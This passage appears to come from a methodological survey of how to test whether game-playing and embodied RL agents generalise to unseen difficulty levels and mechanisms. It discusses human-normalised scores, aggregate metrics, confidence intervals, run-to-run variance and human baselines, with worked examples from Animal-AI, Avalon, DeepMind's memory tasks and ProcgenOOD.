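It is also unclear whether agents of this type could have learned the tool-use tasks at all. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, trained two agents on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, which were public by then. One agent used PPO and the other used DreamerV3, which learns to predict what will happen next and trains on its own predictions. In the original contest, DreamerV3 would have come 25th out of 64 and PPO 61st, one place below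 an agent that acts at random. Longer training or a better curriculum might have helped, but the novelty of the mechanisms can't explain the low scores, because both agents had trained on almost exactly the same tasks as those in the test.

### Can anyone discover the rule?

If nothing in a level suggests that a button raises the bridge, a sensible agent may never press it. Designers can check for this with a solvability run like the one for Avalon's hard levels, giving the players only the information that the agent has. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison*, 52 children aged 6 to 10 played 40 of the Animal-AI tasks. At least six children solved each task, so none was impossible.

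The children had advantages over the agents. They watched a two-minute video, could repeat the tutorial levels as often as they liked, and had twice as much time. They had also been handling real objects for years. Their success shows that someone who already knows how blocks and ramps behave can solve the tasks, but not that an agent could discover this behaviour in one episode. Rules that contradict experience make the comparison fairer. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses such rules in text games, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. People and agents are both unlikely to know such a rule in advance, so if people find it, it can be discovered without prior knowledge.

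Giving the agent a hint avoids the problem, but the task then tests whether the agent can apply a rule rather than discover it. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave three language models that can process images the same 40 tasks, with a prompt that explained ramps, transparent walls and pushable grey blocks. The models, all from 2024, still did worse than the children and never beat the ten best contest entrants on any level of the testbed. This was partly because a model had to write commands such as "turn 45 degrees" without seeing what happened while the agent carried them out, and it often narrowly missed the food. A run to check that a task is solvable should therefore use the agent's controls too.

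### Does the level need the rule?

An agent can sometimes pass a test of a new mechanism with an old behaviour. Experimenters can check for this by running a baseline that ignores the mechanism. In the contest's numerosity tests, the colour-following program did as well as the average entrant, presumably because more food means more coloured pixels. Passing those tests is therefore poor evidence that an agent can compare quantities. The same program failed every detour test, so passing one is better evidence that an agent has the ability being tested.

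Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined such a baseline with matched control levels. In their tests, food drops into a hole or a cup, or rolls behind a wall, and the agent has to go where it went. In the controls, the layout is similar but the food stays visible. Their baseline is a program that approaches visible food and avoids obstacles but remembers nothing. The learned agent in this table used DreamerV3 and had the highest overall score of the ten they trained:

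| Levels | Random agents | Program without memory | DreamerV3 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holes, food visible | 8.7% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| Holes, food hidden | 3.3% | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Wall, food hidden | 3.1% | nearly half | 21.4% |

When the food was hidden in a hole, the learned agent did hardly better than the program without memory. Its 70.4% with visible food is a training score, because it had practised on those levels. The agent passed 21.4% of the wall levels, well above the random agents, but the program without memory passed more than twice as many. If the random agents had been the only baseline, the agent's score might have been mistaken for evidence that it remembers hidden food.

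A baseline covers only the old behaviours that its designer thought of, so it helps to use several kinds of test. An agent that always looks behind the biggest wall would pass many of the wall levels, but this habit would not help it choose among three equal cups. A simpler check is to remove the mechanism. If an agent still reaches the food without the log, the level can be solved without using it.

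### Did the agent know the rule already?

An agent trained from scratch learns only from its training levels, which the experimenter can inspect. If an agent is built on a pretrained model, the pretraining data may include text or video of the mechanism. The Animal-AI tests have been public since the contest, so later models could have been trained on them. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), a successor in which the agent has limbs, withholds some seeds for future tests. This keeps the levels generated from those seeds out of training, but the mechanisms in them could still appear in other training data.

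The usual check is to test on a world released after the model's training data ended. For *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) made twelve new games, most of them in 3D, and showed screenshots to a pretrained model. It recognised none of the new games, whereas it had recognised between 67% and 100% of the games in three older benchmarks. But it could describe the mechanics of half the new games. It can't have remembered these games, so it probably inferred their rules from what similar games look like. A game released after the training data ended may therefore still have rules that are familiar to the model.

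Researchers also have to check the date separately for each model. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) raises this problem for ARC-AGI-3, a set of 2D puzzle games with unexplained rules. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after 25 of the games had become public. Even if the prompt leaves out the benchmark's name, a model might recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games, is also pretrained, so the choice of held-out games matters in the same way.

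For pretrained agents, the safest test uses a new world with rules that other games do not share. A generator can create such rules for each level. DeepMind's XLand 2.0 does this in 3D by setting which objects turn into which others on contact.

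## How should held-out performance be scored?

Lower reward on held-out levels does not necessarily mean that an agent has generalised badly, because harder levels may offer less reward to any player. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a 3D maze task. The agent earns a reward each time it reaches the goal, then reappears at a random place and must find its way back. Trips take longer in a bigger maze, so even a perfect player completes fewer of them in a 120-second episode. People earned 364 on the training levels, 198 in a held-out maze of 15 by 15 units and 86 in one of 27 by 27. An agent whose reward fell by three quarters from the training levels to the largest maze would have declined no more than people did.

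Raw reward can also hide a failure. In another task, the agent sees a series of images in a simulated laboratory and has to look in the direction associated with each one. Training episodes have 50 trials, and extrapolation episodes have 75. One agent with a standard recurrent network earned 33.4 in training and 32.3 in extrapolation, while people earned 50 and 75. The agent's reward barely changed, but it fell from 67% of human performance to 43%.

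### Scoring against people

Faulkner and colleagues correct for this with a human-normalised score, which they compute separately for the training, interpolation and extrapolation levels. At difficulty $d$ it is

$$S(d) = \frac{A(d) - R(d)}{H(d) - R(d)}$$

where $A$, $R$ and $H$ are the average rewards of the agent, a random agent and people at that difficulty. A random agent scores 0 and the average person scores 1. Here is an example with invented numbers:

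| Difficulty | Random agent | People | Agent | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 42 | 32 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 15 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |

The agent's reward falls by 78% from the easiest setting to the hardest, but its normalised score hardly changes. People average 24.3 across all three settings, and the random agent averages 1. If that single human average were used for every setting, the same agent would score 1.33 at the easiest and 0.26 at the hardest.

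Avalon's published scores are hard to compare across difficulty levels because Albrecht and colleagues normalise them by the human average for each task, not for each difficulty. A player's raw score is the energy gained plus a bonus of 0.0001 for each frame left on the clock. People scored zero in 962 of 6,145 episodes, and nearly all the worlds where every one of the first players failed were hard. An agent that matched people on every level would therefore probably score above 1 on easy levels and below 1 on hard ones. Anyone who uses Avalon to test held-out difficulties should use the published recordings of human play to recompute the human averages for each part of the range.

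Normalising by difficulty splits the human data into smaller groups, so each average becomes less certain. In the invented example, if the true human average at 0.8 were 8 or 12 instead of 10, the agent's score there would be 0.88 or 0.58. Most human averages in Faulkner and colleagues' tasks are based on only five trials. Such an error moves every agent's score in the same direction, so it matters little when comparing agents at one setting, but it can create or hide a drop in scores between settings.

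### One number for many tasks

Benchmarks usually combine scores from many tasks into one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compares the common ways of doing this. Suppose agent A has normalised scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 3.1 on eight held-out tasks, and agent B has 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7.

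| Metric | Calculation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all scores | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Median | middle score | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Interquartile mean | average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Optimality gap | average shortfall below 1 (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Agent A has the better mean only because of one task on which it far outscores people. The median and the interquartile mean leave out that task, but they also leave out the two tasks that agent A can't do. The optimality gap counts those failures in full and caps scores at 1. But it can't distinguish an agent that scores half as well as people on every task from one that matches them on half the tasks and scores 0 on the rest, because both have a gap of 0.5.

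Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because it is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and needs fewer training runs than the median to give a stable result. It suits comparisons of two algorithms on a fixed set of games, but it is risky as the main measure of generalisation because it drops the lowest quarter of scores, which may be those from tasks with an unseen mechanism. DeepMind's XLand studies report percentiles across tasks, which keep low scores visible.

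Albrecht and colleagues report both the mean score and the optimality gap. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives the average amount by which scores exceed 1, the average person's score. On Avalon's "avoid" task, an agent trained with IMPALA for 50 million steps had a mean of 0.603 and a gap of 0.551, so the excess was 0.154. About a quarter of its mean therefore came from beating the average person on some levels. Albrecht and colleagues think such wins mostly happen in very short episodes, where the agent simply moves and turns faster.

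The choice of metric can change which agent ranks first, as Agarwal and colleagues found when they compared published algorithms on 55 Atari games, which are 2D. Normalising by another algorithm's score instead of a human's can let a few games dominate the mean. This happened on Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated 2D games, because scores relative to PPO varied so widely. Agarwal and colleagues recommend normalising by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

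### Success against difficulty

An agent that solves every level up to difficulty 0.5 and none above has the same average success rate as one that solves half the levels at every difficulty. The first agent has probably mastered a skill up to some limit, such as the length of its jump. The second fails for a reason mostly unrelated to difficulty, such as not seeing the food in half the worlds. Plotting success rate against difficulty distinguishes the two.

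For a test of extrapolation, the plot should mark the hardest setting that the agent actually reached in training. A sudden drop at that mark suggests that the agent learned something specific to its training range. If the levels were just getting harder, we would expect a steady decline that starts well before that mark. Adding curves for people and for an agent trained on the full range helps to tell these cases apart.

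Performance need not fall steadily as difficulty rises. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of text puzzles, found U-shaped curves when it plotted language models' accuracy against its generator's settings. An average over the whole range would have hidden that shape.

The main problem with such curves is that each point is based on few levels. If an experimenter divides Avalon's difficulty range into fifths, most points for a typical task have only about eight test worlds. Pooling the tasks gives more worlds per point, but the tasks' difficulty scales don't match. Generating more worlds is a better solution. Only the human players are expensive, so an experimenter can plot the agent's success rate over thousands of levels and use the smaller human sample just for normalising.

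### How much can fifty levels show?

If an agent solves 10 of 50 levels, its success rate on those levels is 20%, but its rate over all the levels that the generator could make may be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. For $k$ successes on $n$ levels, with $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

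| Successes | Levels | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 22% to 78% |
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 10 | 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| 15 | 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| 100 | 500 | 20% | 17% to 24% |

The intervals for 10 and 15 successes overlap a lot, so results from 50 levels are weak evidence that the agent with 15 successes is better. If both agents played the same levels, the experimenter can learn more by calculating an interval for the difference in their success rates.

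The more familiar formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives an interval of zero width when an agent fails every level, as if it were certain to fail all future levels too. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval for this reason. Their agents operate computers and phones, but the same statistics apply. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on small samples and also chose the Wilson interval for success-or-failure results.

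A Wilson interval describes one trained network. Training the same algorithm again from a different random start produces another network, which may do much better or worse. If $N$ networks all play the same $M$ levels, the variance of their average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{levels}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NM}$$

where the three $\sigma^2$ terms stand for variation between training runs, variation between levels, and everything else. More levels do nothing to shrink the first term. Suppose that three runs succeed on 10%, 20% and 60% of 1,000 held-out levels. Each figure is accurate to within about three percentage points, yet nobody could say with any confidence how well the algorithm usually generalises.

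In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured this variation with 100 training runs on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, did not extend far enough to include them. If training fails 30% of the time, three runs will all succeed with probability $0.7^3$, or 34%, and five runs with probability 17%. Albrecht and colleagues used five runs for their shorter experiments and three for the longest, and Faulkner and colleagues used three, so they could easily have missed failures that occur this often.

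Tanaka and Mahmood also point out that a confidence interval for the mean narrows as runs accumulate, while the spread between runs does not. They propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With only three or five runs, listing every result is simplest.

Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap to put an interval around a combined score. They draw runs at random with replacement within each task, recalculate the combined score, repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results. In their tests on Atari, this worked well from about ten runs, but the intervals were too narrow with three. The method keeps the levels fixed, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about other levels. D'Oro and colleagues resample the tasks and their configurations as well as the attempts. A test of held-out difficulty could similarly resample both levels and training runs.

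Researchers can rarely retrain a large pretrained model several times, but they can vary the levels and repeat the agent's attempts at each one. Repeated attempts are useful because such agents often choose their actions partly at random. They show how reliably the agent solves a particular level, so five attempts on each of 50 levels are not equivalent to one attempt on each of 250 levels. Counting a level as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds gives a higher number than the zero-shot success rate, which should be calculated from single attempts.

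The choice of network can also bias the result. Faulkner and colleagues used the held-out scores from the point in training when smoothed training reward was highest. This avoids picking the network that happens to do best on the held-out levels. But a peak in training reward is partly luck, which does not carry over to the held-out levels, so the method somewhat exaggerates the generalisation gap.

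### Which people, and how much practice?

A human-normalised score of 0.5 is hard to interpret unless you know who the humans were. Avalon's players spent about three hours on set-up and practice, including at least two practice worlds for each task, and most then played around 200 test levels each. They could reset a world when they failed or got stuck, and those resets did not count towards the five recorded playthroughs. Because the players were fairly practised and some of their failures were left out, the human baseline is a stricter standard for the agents.

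Practised players are a reasonable comparison for harder levels of a familiar task, because the agent has practised too. If the test uses an unseen mechanism, it should be new to the human players as well. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) collected a first-attempt baseline for the 2D puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3*. Ten members of the public tried each game once, for at most 30 minutes, without being told the rules or the goal. The human scores for SIMA 2 also come from first attempts. GameWorld, a set of 170 game tasks described in *VISTA* (2026), has baselines from one novice and one expert who had studied the rules and practised the controls. Both players had the same limit as the agents, 100 actions per task. Reporting both baselines is a good idea, but each should come from more than one person.

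People also learn during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* measures this by comparing the fewest actions anyone needed on a first attempt with an estimate of the fewest possible for a player who already knows the rules. The difference is the number of extra actions needed to find out how the game works. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a player who knows the rules may therefore be exploring about as efficiently as a person playing for the first time.

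If people played the levels in order of difficulty, they would reach the hardest ones with the most practice. This would raise the human average on those levels and make the agent appear to fall behind as difficulty increases. Albrecht and colleagues avoided this by choosing each player's levels at random.

The human average in a human-normalised score should include the people who failed. A game entered ARC-AGI-3 if at least two of its ten players completed it, and the human standard for each level uses only the players who finished that level. So although people solved all the games, a typical person might not have solved a given one.

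Time limits for human baselines need the same care, and researchers often don't report them. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on image question-answering benchmarks. Forty-nine had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time allowed and any important differences from the AI's test. These details are equally relevant to human baselines in 3D worlds.

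### What a report has to state

To let readers check a claim of generalisation, a report should give:

- the difficulty range and mechanisms that the agent actually met in training, and what the held-out levels added
- the number of held-out levels at each difficulty setting, and how the experimenter chose them
- the raw scores of the agent, the random agent and people at each setting, along with the normalised scores
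- the result of every training run, and the rule for choosing which network to test
- an interval for each main result, and whether it covers variation between levels, between runs or both
- the number of attempts per level, the time limit and anything the agent could carry over between attempts
- who the human players were, how much they had practised, and whether they had the same limits and controls as the agent

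## What happens at difficulty settings the agent never trained on?

In 2019 Faulkner and colleagues at DeepMind tested agents on 13 first-person tasks that require memory, using settings between and beyond those the agents had trained on. At the training settings, their best agent matched or beat people on eight of the tasks. At the held-out settings, it still did about as well as people on a few tasks, but on others it did little better than random play.

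### Thirteen tasks in four sizes

Each task has a setting that determines how much the agent must remember, how long it must remember it, or how large an area it must search. Faulkner and colleagues trained the agents on a small and a large version of each task, chosen with equal probability. They tested interpolation on a medium version and extrapolation on an extra-large one.

| Task | Setting | Small and large (training) | Medium | Extra-large |
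|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible goal in a maze | side of the maze | 11 and 21 | 15 | 27 |
| Three other goal tasks | side of the arena | 10 and 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Spot the difference, three versions | seconds of waiting | 0 and 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Spot the difference, many objects | number of objects | 2–3 and 5–6 | 4 | 7 |
| Transitive inference | objects in the ranking | 5 and 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Change detection | seconds of delay | 2–8 and 64–128 | 16–32 | 130–250 |
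| What then where | seconds of delay | 4–8 and 32–128 | 16–64 | 132–256 |
| Look directions, picture recognition | trials per episode | 50 and 50 | 40 | 75 |

The goal tasks work like the maze task in the previous section: the agent is rewarded each time it returns to the goal. In two of these tasks the goal is invisible, so the agent has to find it by chance once and then remember where it was. In "spot the difference", the agent looks at objects in one room, waits in a corridor, and then has to find the object that has changed in a second room. In "transitive inference", the agent sees pairs of objects that are next to each other in a ranking and learns which of each pair is worth more. It then has to choose between two objects it has not seen together. The last three rows of the table are picture tests in a simulated psychology laboratory. In the final row, the medium version is shorter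 than anything in training, so it does not test interpolation.

The best agent has two kinds of memory. A recurrent network, which updates an internal state at every step, keeps a running summary of the episode. A separate episodic memory stores the network's state at each step, along with a key that makes it possible to find that state again. At every step the agent retrieves the ten stored moments most similar to the present one and feeds their weighted average back into the recurrent network:

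$$m_t = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \propto \frac{1}{\epsilon + \lVert q_t - k_j \rVert^2}$$

Here $q_t$ describes the present moment, $k_j$ is the key of a stored moment, $v_j$ is the network's state at that moment, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A stored moment gets more weight when its key is closer to $q_t$. The memory is empty at the start of each episode. During training, the network also learns to distinguish what it will observe next from other observations, which gives it a more useful internal description of the scene.

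Faulkner and colleagues removed these parts in various combinations. The averages below cover all 13 tasks, as percentages of human performance:

| Agent | Training | Medium | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network alone | 73.0 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| With the prediction task | 77.6 | 42.7 | 37.7 |
| With episodic memory | 78.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| With both | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |

The prediction task and the episodic memory improved training scores by similar amounts when added separately. At the held-out settings, the memory helped about four times as much as the prediction task.

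### Small gaps and large ones

The averages hide very different results on individual tasks. The next table gives the full agent's human-normalised scores, calculated from the published rewards with the formula in the previous section. For the maze and for transitive inference, the human training score is the average of the small and large versions. (The figure of 364 given earlier for people in the maze is for the small version. In the large one they earned 104.)

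| Task | Training | Medium | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look directions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Picture recognition | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Change detection | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| What then where | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Spot the difference, basic | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Spot the difference, objects always seen | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Spot the difference, many objects | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
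| Spot the difference, motion | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Transitive inference | 1.95 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| Visible goal, arena with buildings | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Invisible goal, arena with buildings | 1.80 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Invisible goal, empty arena | 2.71 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Visible goal in a maze | 2.36 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The training column averages 1.29, well above the published 92.9%, so the published average apparently limits the effect of scores above 1.

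The agent scored almost as well as in training on look directions and picture recognition, even with 50% more trials and pictures it had never seen. Both tasks require it to find an exact match for a picture shown earlier in the episode, and looking up a match works the same way whatever the picture shows. Its training and test scores were also nearly equal on the motion version of "spot the difference", but only because both were about what it would get by picking one of the two blocks at random.

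Faulkner and colleagues observed that the gap tended to be wider on harder tasks. The many-object version of "spot the difference" fits this pattern, since the agent was well below people in training and fell much further. But if "harder" means harder for the agent, the four goal tasks do not fit, because they had the largest gaps even though the agent was far better than people at them in training.

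### The invisible goal in an empty arena

The most extreme case is the invisible goal in an arena with no buildings, where the agent has only the sky to navigate by. These are the average rewards for episodes of up to 200 seconds:

| | Training (10 and 20) | Medium (15) | Extra-large (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 13.04 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| People | 4.90 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| Random agent | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

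The human-normalised scores are therefore:

$$S_{\text{train}} = \frac{13.04 - 0.15}{4.90 - 0.15} \approx 2.71$$

$$S_{\text{medium}} = \frac{0.23 - 0.15}{1.70 - 0.15} \approx 0.05$$

$$S_{\text{extra-large}} = \frac{0.07 - 0.03}{0.30 - 0.03} \approx 0.15$$

In training, the agent's advantage over random play was 2.7 times as large as people's. In the medium arena, it was only 5% as large as people's, even though the agent had trained on both a smaller and a larger arena.

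The raw rewards suggest that the agent scored close to random play at both held-out sizes. The rise from 0.05 to 0.15 does not mean that it coped better with the largest arena, because the human average used as the divisor there is too uncertain. That average is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.30, from ten trials. Since rewards can't be negative, the two numbers are equal only if a single trial produced all the reward, so nine of the ten human attempts evidently earned nothing.

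The task's reward structure probably makes the fall steeper. Once the agent has found the goal, it can use its memory to return repeatedly. In the similar task with buildings, Faulkner and colleagues saw the full agent take shorter and shorter routes to the invisible goal within an episode. But if the agent never finds the goal, it has no location to remember, so becoming only somewhat worse at the first search could lose it most of its reward even if its memory worked as well as before.

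### The goals had moved too

The main objection to treating these results as a test of difficulty is that Faulkner and colleagues also changed other features of the tasks. In the arenas, the training goals were always in the northwest or southeast quarter, and the held-out goals were in the other two. In the maze, the goals moved from the northern half to the southern half. The other tasks switched to new colours, pictures, digits or patterns of movement. Faulkner and colleagues made these changes to catch agents that had merely memorised what the training levels looked like, but as a result, a fall in reward has at least two possible causes.

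In the empty arena, an agent could earn plenty of reward in training by searching only the northwest and southeast. This habit would fail on the held-out levels at any arena size. The poor result in the medium arena suggests something like this happened, because an agent that can find an invisible goal in a 20 by 20 arena should also be able to find one in a 15 by 15 arena.

However, the agent may not have been able to do this at 20 by 20. The training reward is an average over both sizes, so an agent that earned 26 in the small arena and almost nothing in the large one would also average 13. Such an agent would have mastered only the small arena, and the medium arena would be harder than anything it could do. Separate training scores for the two sizes would show whether this happened. To separate the effect of size from that of goal position, the experimenters would also need to test the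 agent on the old sizes with new goal positions, and on new sizes with the old goal positions. Faulkner and colleagues reported neither.

Comparing the medium and extra-large levels avoids part of the problem, since both have the new goal positions or new appearances and differ mainly in size. The full agent's average fell from 92.9% in training to 56.2% on the medium levels, and only slightly further, to 52.6%, on the extra-large levels. Most of the loss therefore occurred at settings that should have been no harder than training.

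Only three tasks show a clear further fall between medium and extra-large, and in two of them it says little about memory:

- With many objects in "spot the difference", the agent's reward fell from 0.27 to 0.10. Picking blindly among four objects would succeed 25% of the time, and among seven objects 14% of the time. The agent may simply have been guessing at both settings.
- In "what then where", the agent has to remember a digit and then where it appeared among four. Its reward fell by 33%. A network with no memory, which could only guess, fell by 31%, so the longer delays probably hurt something other than recall.

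The third is the visible goal among buildings, where the full agent's score fell from 0.53 to 0.22. Another version of the agent, which had learned to reconstruct its current image and reward instead of predicting what came next, did much better. It scored 1.55 in training, 1.07 in the medium arena and 0.87 in the extra-large one, so neither the new sizes nor the new goal positions made the task impossible for an agent of this type. But it scored only 0.19 and 0.21 when the goal among the buildings was invisible. This may be because an agent can correct a bad search habit as soon as a visible goal comes into view.

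A later 3D benchmark has a similar problem. *LevDoom* (Tomilin, Dai and colleagues, 2022) modifies four scenarios in the first-person shooter *Doom* to create five difficulty levels for each, set by the number of modifications combined. According to the *LevDoom* repository, some modifications make the game harder, such as faster enemies and added obstacles, but others change the wall textures or camera height. In one scenario, level 3 combines resized flying enemies with mossy brick walls. LevDoom's *Reinforcement Learning Module* describes training agents on levels 0 and 1 and testing them on levels 2 to 4. Tomilin and colleagues report that popular algorithms failed in the modified worlds. An agent that fails at level 3 may be unable to hit the new enemies, or it may fail because the walls look different.

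### Longer corridors with nothing else new

A simpler environment can show what happens when only the scale changes. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a non-3D maze in which the agent receives a few numbers instead of an image. At the start of each corridor, a cue tells the agent whether to turn left or right at the end. The next corridor has a new cue, so the agent has to discard the old one. The experimenters can change the length and number of corridors without changing how anything looks.

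The experiments compared several kinds of memory, with ten training runs each. An agent succeeds only if it takes every turn correctly. When corridor lengths varied from 1 to 5 in both training and testing, an agent with an LSTM, a common recurrent network, succeeded every time, whether there were 1, 3, 5 or 10 corridors. An agent with a transformer, the network type used in language models, succeeded in 47%, 15%, 4% and 0% of episodes respectively. Guessing at each turn would give 50%, 13%, 3% and 0.1%, so the transformer had learned almost nothing in these settings.

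After training on corridors of up to 5 steps, the LSTM agent had partial success on corridors of 10 steps. This is a fairly mild extrapolation, and only of scale. The agent sees its position as a fraction of the corridor's length, so a longer corridor never puts it at an unfamiliar position and only requires it to remember the cue for longer.

After training on three corridors of varying length, the transformer succeeded in 38% of episodes with five corridors, with a standard error of 21 percentage points. When trained on corridors of a fixed length, it generalised to fewer corridors but not to more. Shchendrigin and colleagues call testing on fewer corridors "interpolation", a term they use for any setting easier than training, not just for settings between two trained ones.

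The LSTM's advantage may come from its gates, the parts of the network that learn what to keep and what to discard. A recurrent network without gates generalised in only a few settings. One with simpler gates did better, but handled changes in length less well than the LSTM. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that learning when to forget matters most. The LSTM is not better at memory tasks in general, however. In a grid world where the agent had to remember a single coloured cube, the LSTM agent succeeded in 52% of episodes and the transformer agent in all of them. On harder versions with several moving cubes, every agent scored zero.

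The transformer's failures are weak evidence that transformers generalise badly, because in most cases it had not learned the training task either. Shchendrigin and colleagues think that infrequent rewards may have made its training unstable. Success rates also fall as corridors are added, even if the agent remains equally good at each turn. An agent that takes 90% of turns correctly gets through three corridors 73% of the time and ten corridors 35% of the time. The success rate per turn would be a better measure of whether the agent's skill generalises.

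Details of training can matter as much as the type of agent. Researchers had reported that policies written as short programs generalise better than neural networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, repeated such comparisons in a racing simulator, a parking task and the grid world Karel. With a few changes, such as fewer inputs and rewards that encouraged cautious behaviour, the networks did as well as the programs or better. The paper explains this with two conditions: the set of possible policies must contain one that generalises, and training must be able to find it. An agent that fails at a held-out setting might therefore have succeeded with a different training set-up.

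Results from 3D worlds outside procedurally generated tasks are also encouraging. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) report that a single policy generalised reliably to unseen conditions in the racing simulator *Gran Turismo 7*, where it raced 100 vehicles that were new to it. An unfamiliar car handles differently but is not necessarily harder to drive, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform on a more difficult track.

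### From easy tasks to hard ones in text worlds

None of the agents trained in these memory studies was built on a pretrained language model. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard tasks for agents that were. They used two text worlds, where the agent reads descriptions and types commands. ALFWorld has household tasks, and ScienceWorld has simple science experiments. The usual held-out tasks in these worlds are of the same types as the training tasks, and one fine-tuned model solved 94.1% of those in ALFWorld, more than the scripted expert that comes with the environment. The researchers therefore made a stricter test by fine-tuning models only on task types they classed as easy and holding out the types they classed as hard.

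The table shows the success rates of one model, Ministral 3-8B. The retrieved examples, which the agent can read before it acts, are records of earlier attempts at similar tasks, mostly by scripted experts.

| Ministral 3-8B | ALFWorld, easy | ALFWorld, hard | ScienceWorld, easy | ScienceWorld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no examples | 8.2% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Fine-tuned on easy tasks | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
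| The same, with examples added at test time | 97.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuned and tested with examples | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

Scores normally fall somewhat on hard tasks, even without a failure to generalise. In the 2D puzzles of *Agentick* (2026), an agent trained at every difficulty still did worst on the expert levels. In ALFWorld, though, the model solved 88.5% of the hard tasks with suitable examples, so they were within its abilities, and most of the drop from 98.6% to 34.4% was a failure to apply what it had learned. The original model solved none of the hard tasks, so fine-tuning on easy ones did help, but far less than the score on easy tasks would suggest.

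The agent reached 88.5% with examples from hard tasks, so this is not a zero-shot result in the usual sense. It could read how someone else had handled the same type of problem. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues found that a much smaller collection, with five examples for each hard task type, also worked well. In ALFWorld, the agent could improve on a second try by reading the record of its failed first attempt, but in ScienceWorld, rereading its own attempts made it worse.

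"Hard" in these splits also means a different type of task rather than a larger version of the same one, such as a bigger maze. An agent might train on cleaning objects and then have to heat one, an action it never practised. Many of the hard ALFWorld tasks do combine steps from the easy ones, but the results are still better evidence about unfamiliar types of task than about higher difficulty settings of a familiar one.

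### Holding out difficulty and appearance separately

The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, or ProcgenOOD, provides the controls that the DeepMind study lacked, although its games are 2D. It extends the Procgen games, in which agents usually train on 500 levels and then play new ones from the same generator, by letting experimenters withhold some values of one feature from training. The feature can be platform difficulty, backgrounds, player appearance or enemy appearance, though not every game supports every option and two games support none. If the feature has a natural order, experimenters can withhold the top of the range to test extrapolation or a section in the middle to test interpolation.

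In CoinRun, one agent could train with every background but without the hardest platforms, and another with every platform but only half the backgrounds. Each would then be tested on levels with the feature missing from its training. If only the first agent did badly, platform difficulty would be the likely cause. If both did badly, this would show that unfamiliar backgrounds alone can also cause failure. A third agent could train with both restrictions to show whether the two problems make each other worse.

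The example code for the US Army Research Lab's benchmark withholds about half the backgrounds in training and then tests the agent on all of them. If an agent solved 80% of levels with familiar backgrounds and 40% with unfamiliar ones, its overall score would be about 60%, which would show only half of the drop. Experimenters should therefore score the levels with unfamiliar backgrounds separately. The lab has released the benchmark's code, but the documentation lists the paper and experimental results as still to come.

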